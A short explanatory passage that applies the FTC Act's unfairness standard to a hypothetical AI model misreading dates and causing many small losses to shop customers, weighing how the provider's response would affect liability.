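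The federal rule that best fits the misread dates is the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The FTC could therefore add up the 100,000 losses without showing that they came from a single incident. Customers couldn't reasonably have avoided the losses, since they had no way to know which model a shop was using.

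The FTC would still have to show that the provider acted unfairly. The provider would have a good defence if it released a version that was better in most respects and corrected the dates within a week of learning they were wrong, but not if it knew about the fault and left it in place for six months. The FTC would also have to find out about the fault, which neither the shops nor the provider would have to report. A customer who complained to the FTC would probably name only the shop.
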